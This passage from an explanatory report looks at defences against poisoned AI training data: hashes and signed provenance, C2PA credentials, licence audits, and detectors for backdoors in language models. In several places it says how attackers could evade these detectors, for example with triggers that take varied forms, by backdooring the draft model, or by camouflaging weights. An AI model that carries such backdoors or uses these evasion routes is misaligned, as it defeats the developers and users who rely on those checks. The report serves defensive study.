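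Having several issuers also partly addresses the worry about central control, since no single office could shut a person out of the internet. But Douceur's result means that somebody has to vouch for identities, and a dishonest issuer could still vouch for people who do not exist. A government could issue itself ten thousand credentials to flood a site with votes, and the privacy protection would make them hard to tell apart from real citizens' credentials. The site could stop accepting that issuer's credentials, but this would lock out every honest person who relied on them.

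## Tests of checks on the origin and integrity of data

A platform can know who its contributors are and still train on bad records. Someone can swap a file after an honest contributor submits it, or a contributor with a genuine passport can submit false data. Hashes, signatures and provenance records help detect swapped files. To catch data that was false when submitted, a developer has to examine the data itself or the model trained on it.

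### One photograph from newspaper to training set

Suppose a local newspaper publishes a photograph of a flooded bridge with a caption that names the wrong town. The publisher of an image dataset lists the picture's web address, caption and hash. Two years later, a developer downloads the picture and compares its hash with the listed one. If the newspaper's domain has lapsed and its new owner serves a different picture, the hashes won't match, and the developer can discard the picture.

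A hash comparison fails even when a file was changed for a harmless reason. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) notes that changing a single bit of a file changes its hash. If a newspaper compresses a photograph so that its pages load faster, a developer who relies on the comparison will discard an authentic picture.

The developer also has to trust the list. An intruder on the dataset publisher's server could change an address to point to another picture and update the hash to match. A digital signature protects against this. The publisher uses a private key to compute a signature from the whole list. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the private key can sign a changed list.

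| What happens | Hash alone | Signed list of hashes |
|---|---|---|
| The domain's new owner swaps the picture | Detected | Detected |
| The newspaper compresses the picture | False alarm | False alarm |
| An intruder changes the picture's address and its hash | Missed | Detected |
| The intruder also steals the private key | Missed | Missed |
| The caption names the wrong town from the start | Missed | Missed |

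The wrong caption passes an integrity check because nobody has altered it. If the newspaper signed its own captions, the signature would prove who made the false statement, and a developer who found one bad caption could check everything else signed with that key. But unless someone limits who can get keys, a dishonest publisher can use a new one for every batch. This is the problem Douceur described, in which one party uses many identities.

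The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), written jointly by agencies from four countries, recommends continuing these checks inside the developer's own systems. It tells organisations to sign a dataset when they receive it, and anyone who later revises the data to sign the revision. A cropped or resized picture should become a new entry with a note of the change. Before each training run, the organisation should check the database's certificate and abort the run if the check fails. This would make it much harder for an employee or a hacker to alter records unnoticed.

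Hashing would do little against false data from the open web. The agencies acknowledge that a crawled page has no original, approved version to hash. A crawler that hashes a page also hashes any false comments already on it, and the hash then protects those comments from alteration.

### Credentials that travel with the file

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for attaching a signature to the media file itself. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the standard's basic unit, the manifest, as a set of signed statements about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. A hash ties the manifest to the file, and a certificate links the signing key to its owner. Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera to attach these manifests, so a photographer could sign the picture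 of the bridge at the scene.

The credentials would not correct the caption. According to *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), a valid signature identifies the signing key and shows that nobody has changed the manifest since it was signed, but does not show that the manifest's statements are true. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a Microsoft report, similarly concludes that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer.

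*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) argues that the standard also fails at the narrower job of detecting changes. In its clearest example, a photographer got a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI-generated image as if the camera had taken it. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one approved checking tool still reported the signature as valid and another reported it as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. To protect privacy, the standard makes checking for revoked certificates optional.

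Golaszewski and colleagues also changed the location recorded in a picture from Google's Pixel 10 Pro without invalidating the picture's signature. The signature didn't cover the location, so that people could remove it later. This is a sensible privacy feature, but it means a developer can't rely on the location.

Expiry may cause more trouble for training data. An image that the Arizona Secretary of State's office signed in a pilot programme passed the check in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. Developers use image datasets for years, so if they rejected images with failed signatures, they would gradually lose genuine ones. Version 2.3 of the standard, from January 2026, adopted some of the researchers' suggestions, but version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

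### How many pictures carry credentials

Very few pictures on the web carry C2PA credentials. Each month IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, crawls recent articles and samples their main photographs. In the crawl of November 1, 2026, IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) found C2PA credentials on about 40 of 7,350 images (0.54%) from 477 publishers. Older kinds of IPTC metadata, such as a photographer's name or a copyright notice, appeared on 9.9%.

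The few credentials that exist may not identify the pictures a developer most wants. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) breaks down the 15 signed images found in July among 6,845. OpenAI had signed six, which suggests that its image generator made them, and four came from IPTC's own website. The rest carried certificates from Adobe and Canva, which make editing software. Thirteen of the 15 passed validation, one had changed since signing, and one had an expired certificate. A developer who accepted only images with valid credentials would have kept several AI-generated pictures and discarded nearly all the news photographs.

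Many files lose their metadata on the way to the reader. IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026) reports that 89.3% of the images it sampled in September had no embedded metadata, compared with 80% in a 2018 study by another organisation. The two studies sampled images differently, so the rise is uncertain, though IPTC's method should, if anything, have understated the share of images without metadata. IPTC also can't easily tell whether a publisher never added metadata or a delivery network removed it while resizing the image.

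Social media platforms remove credentials too. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it carried credentials and posted it on eight platforms. All eight removed the credentials, and only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description that users had to click to open. One video is a small test, but a platform's software probably treats most uploads the same way.

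Larger audits have measured whether platforms label AI content. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports a second audit of more than 200 items. The best platforms labelled 67%, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. These figures are less useful to a developer than the Post's test, because a platform can read a file's credentials and show a label but still strip the credentials from the file that a crawler downloads.

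The fact that a picture lacks credentials is therefore almost no evidence against its authenticity. None of these measurements covers text, which makes up most of a language model's training data.

### What dataset records leave out

Developers often build on datasets that other people have collected, repackaged and renamed several times. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced 1,858 fine-tuning datasets to their original sources. More than 70% of the licences listed on GitHub and Hugging Face were "Unspecified". Of the Hugging Face licences examined, 66% were in a different category from the one the original author had chosen, often a more permissive one. The researchers cut the unspecified share to 30% by reading papers and repositories by hand, so much of the missing information existed but people had failed to pass it on.

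*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) was a second audit, covering nearly 4,000 datasets. It found that the licence conflicted with the terms of the original source for more than 55% of the content. Only 21% of the text, measured in tokens, carried a non-commercial licence, but 99.8% had a non-commercial restriction on at least one of its sources. This was often because a chatbot had written the text and its maker forbids using the output to build competitors.

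A licence is one of the easiest facts about a dataset to record, so if it gets lost when somebody repackages the data, the names of the people who wrote the records have probably been lost too. That makes these audits relevant here, although they did not look for planted text and a wrong licence doesn't make a record false.

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) measures broken links more directly. The Hugging Face models it studied named 12,514 different training datasets, but the researchers could match only 10,193 of these names to a dataset on the site, leaving nearly one in five unmatched. Only 27.59% of the models trained on datasets with a complete licence and copyright notice kept the notice.

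A dataset's creators can also record its origin incorrectly. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) found two datasets for which the paper's methods section contradicted the abstract's claim about the data's origin. It recommends that creators compare the two sections before publishing.

These gaps matter most after an attack. If someone discovers 250 planted documents in a popular dataset, the owners of models trained on it need to know. But *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data in a form that software can read. The owners of the rest would have to remember what data they used, or ask whoever trained the model they built on.

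### Searching the data for outliers

A developer who can't verify where records came from can look for ones that seem out of place. The NSA and its partners recommend running anomaly detection before training to remove data points that deviate statistically from the rest. Like the crawl filters, this should catch gibberish more easily than a planted rule in ordinary prose.

The number of legitimate documents makes planted ones harder to find. A detector that wrongly flagged one in a thousand of Olmo 3's 9.7 billion filtered documents would flag 9.7 million, so even if it found all 250 planted documents, nobody could pick them out by reading. The developer could delete everything flagged and lose only 0.1% of the data. That would be worthwhile if the errors were random, but the detector is more likely to wrongly flag unusual documents, such as specialist manuals and pages in less common languages.

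Outlier detection can also run on the inputs to a finished model. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) tested this on models that handle both images and text. The backdoors came from tampering with the models, not from planted records, but a trigger word activated them in the same way. On an image-search task, the detector flagged 1,386 of 1,500 triggered inputs (92.4%) and 9.93% of clean ones. On another task, where the trigger made the model refuse to answer, the detector flagged all 500 triggered prompts and 2.6% of clean ones.

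The 9.93% false-positive rate would be a serious problem in use. If 10 of 10,000 queries contained a trigger, the detector would catch about nine of them and wrongly flag about 990 harmless queries. The researchers calibrated the detector against the same backdoors they tested, so the results don't show how it would perform against an attacker who knew about it. Its best feature may be that it identified the trigger word, which gives an investigator something to search for in the training data. For the refusal backdoor, it did this in 499 of 500 cases.

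*SpecGuard* (2026) detects backdoors using a common method for speeding up chatbots, in which a small "draft" model proposes the next few words and the main model accepts or rejects them. When a backdoor activates, the main model's output diverges from the draft model's proposals, so it accepts fewer of them. In the main experiments, at most 0.3% of triggered queries looked like clean ones. False alarms came mostly from short answers, where a few rejected words change the acceptance rate substantially.

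An attacker who knew about SpecGuard would try to plant the same backdoor in the draft model, so that both models would agree on the malicious answer. The researchers identify this as the serious case. The attacker might not need to do any extra work, because a developer who pretrains both models on the same crawl would expose both to the same planted documents.

### Tracing an output back to a record

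If a model has already done something wrong, its developer can try to trace the behavior to the training data. The simplest method is to search the data for the words the model wrote. This could be very effective for the agent backdoor described earlier, because the planted documents had to teach the model a particular command, which an investigator could search for. It helps less when the model expresses a false belief in its own words.

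Other methods estimate how much each record influenced an answer. In principle, the developer would retrain the model without the record and see whether the answer changed. Retraining once per record is impossible at this scale, so researchers use the model's parameters to approximate the result.

Repetition can defeat even the exact version of this test. If 300 planted documents teach a backdoor and 250 would have been enough, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each looks harmless. The investigator has to remove them as a group, which requires a way to find the group. Provenance records would help, since the documents might share a domain, an account or a signing key.

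Few tests seem to report detection and false-alarm rates for tracing bad output to its source documents across a full pretraining corpus. A fair test would plant a known set of documents, give the investigator only the bad output, and count how many planted documents and how many others the search returned. The planted documents should express the same claim in different words, because an attacker who expected a text search would vary the wording.

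### Scanning a finished model

Someone who downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data, so researchers have looked for signs of backdoors in the model itself. Microsoft's scanner relies on models' tendency to memorise planted examples. It gets the model to write freely, looks for strings that recur in the output, and ranks them by how much they act like a trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. For a backdoor that made models write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models.

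Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 20%, the scanner would still pass all 13 about one time in 18.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) challenges the assumption behind Microsoft's scanner. The paper tested a backdoor that responded to obsessive writing about Harry Potter instead of a fixed string. When the model wrote freely 512 times, only one of the results was related to the backdoor, and even that one would not have activated it. The experiment covered only this step of the scanner, but the result suggests that an attacker could avoid detection by choosing a trigger that can take many forms.

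Another method compares how fine-tuning changed a model's parameters with how it changed those of clean models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that the method detected all 50 backdoored models in one run. At first it also flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After the researchers adjusted for the overall size of the changes, it flagged no clean models. The original false-alarm rate had looked low because every clean model used to measure it had the same training recipe.

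| Check | Backdoors detected | False alarms | Did the attacker adapt to the check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input detector, image search | 92.4% of triggered inputs | 9.93% of clean inputs | No, the researchers calibrated the check to the attack |
| Input detector, refusals | 100% of triggered inputs | 2.6% of clean inputs | No, for the same reason |
| Microsoft's scanner | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 models | None described |
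| Parameter scan | 50 of 50 models | 0 of 6 models after a correction | Partly, by camouflaging some layers |

The test of the parameter scan was the hardest of these, since some of the attackers tried to camouflage the backdoor. But the camouflage never changed the model's sixth to eighth layers, which gave the strongest signal, and an attacker who had read the paper would start with those layers. The scan was also less decisive on other models than on the one the researchers had developed it with, and its threshold for one of them, Qwen, is based on a single clean model.

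### Official guidance

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, released the joint guidance in May 2025. Its notice, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), recommends the guidance to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, and secondarily for companies that train large models.

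Besides hashes and signatures, the NSA and its partners advise these organisations to consider requiring suppliers of datasets and models to certify formally that what they supply is free from known compromised data. The word "known" makes the certificate much easier to sign, because a supplier who has never looked for planted records can truthfully say that it knows of none. Ideally, the agencies also want suppliers to describe their filters and provide evidence such as test results, which would be more informative.

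The agencies suggest adding more clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples so that the model forgets them. Souly and colleagues' results, published later that year, suggest that this would do little against a simple backdoor, though it may still help against a general loss of quality. The agencies also say that sudden changes in a model's performance are more likely to mean an attack than gradual ones, but routine monitoring would usually miss a backdoor until somebody used the trigger.

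The agencies call filtering "a best-effort endeavor" and say it is impractical for now to prescribe precise methods. NIST describes the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues as voluntary guidance, so companies do not have to follow its advice to publish hashes.

### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Article 15 requires them to have a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must also take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that include data poisoning and attacks on pretrained components. The inclusion of pretrained components matters because many providers fine-tune a model that someone else has trained.

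The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Article 15 sets no minimum detection rate, so a regulator will have to decide whether a provider that bought a scanner and ran it once has done enough. The article doesn't apply to a chatbot merely because many people use it.

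Article 53 separately requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. Outsiders could use this summary to check whether a model was trained on a compromised source, but they could not learn from a list of sources how the developer had vetted them or whether it had looked for planted records.

### What developers disclose

Many developers publish less about their data than they used to. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that the share of Hugging Face downloads that went to models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. The 2025 figure is much higher than the 7.1% of models that declare their data, partly because it counts downloads, so a few popular models have a large effect.

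Graf and colleagues could test planted comments against Olmo 3's filters only because its developers, who are among the most open, let others run them. Outsiders cannot repeat the test on the data of a company that keeps its filters secret.

If a developer publishes its filters, an attacker can run them and revise a document until it passes, although this barely helped when Graf and colleagues tried it. A developer that worries about this could keep its filters private and publish the share of planted test documents they catch. Beyond stating that it filters its data for quality, it could also say whether it removes comment sections, whether it limits how much of its data may come from one source, and how it checks the people who write its fine-tuning examples, since the general statement doesn't include any of this information.

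### Using only approved sources

Organisations can limit themselves to data from approved sources instead of looking for bad records among billions. The NSA and its partners advise using authoritative sources as far as possible. They recommend that organisations without the resources to check crawled data avoid using it until some kind of trust infrastructure exists.

*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), an eight-terabyte collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, shows that developers can be selective about sources and still assemble a large corpus. The developers used the Data Provenance Initiative's records to choose its datasets of question-answering and similar tasks. They kept those with an open licence and recognised public-domain sources, and excluded text written by models. They chose the sources mainly for legal reasons, but the same records would make it easier to remove a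 source that turned out to be compromised.

A list of approved sites would have blocked Germain's hot-dog article, the fake support pages on new websites and the mazes of generated text. An attacker would instead have to get a false record onto a site already judged reliable. This is harder than registering a domain, but the report of the invented eye disease reached a medical journal, and fraudsters put fake phone numbers on university and government websites. Approving a newspaper's site also lets in its reader comments unless the developer removes them.

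Somebody also has to write the list, and the agencies' guidance on this is inconsistent. They recommend authoritative sources, but in their advice on crawled data they call judgements about which domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient". For that data they prefer to trust content that appears on many websites, a rule that Carlini and colleagues raised.

Checks on the origin of data do the most harm to people whose work is already scarce in it. In Longpre and colleagues' audit, organisations in North America and Europe had created the datasets holding 93% of the text, while those in Africa and South America accounted for less than 0.2% of the content in any medium. A developer who approved only established, well-documented datasets would preserve this imbalance or make it worse. Suppose a crawl contains 1,000 Swahili pages for every million English ones. If reviewers who mostly read English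 approve the sources of 30% of the English pages and 3% of the Swahili pages, the ratio falls to 100 Swahili pages per million English ones.

Strict technical requirements would also exclude famous publishers. IPTC found no embedded photo metadata at 377 of the 477 publishers it crawled, and its comparison with 2019 lists The New York Times and The Guardian among those whose sampled pictures carried no credit. A new local newspaper, by contrast, may sign every photograph correctly and still have no reputation for a reviewer to check.

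Excluding small publishers can also help an attacker later, because a model trained on almost no text in a language has less learned information to counter false pages that a search returns. A developer could reduce this harm by having people who read the language review unapproved sources instead of rejecting them outright, and by limiting how many records each new source may supply until it has a history. A limit of 50 documents per source would require an attacker to use at least five sources to plant 250. That is a small obstacle if a source is only a domain name, but requiring each source to belong to a different, identifiable publisher would make it larger.
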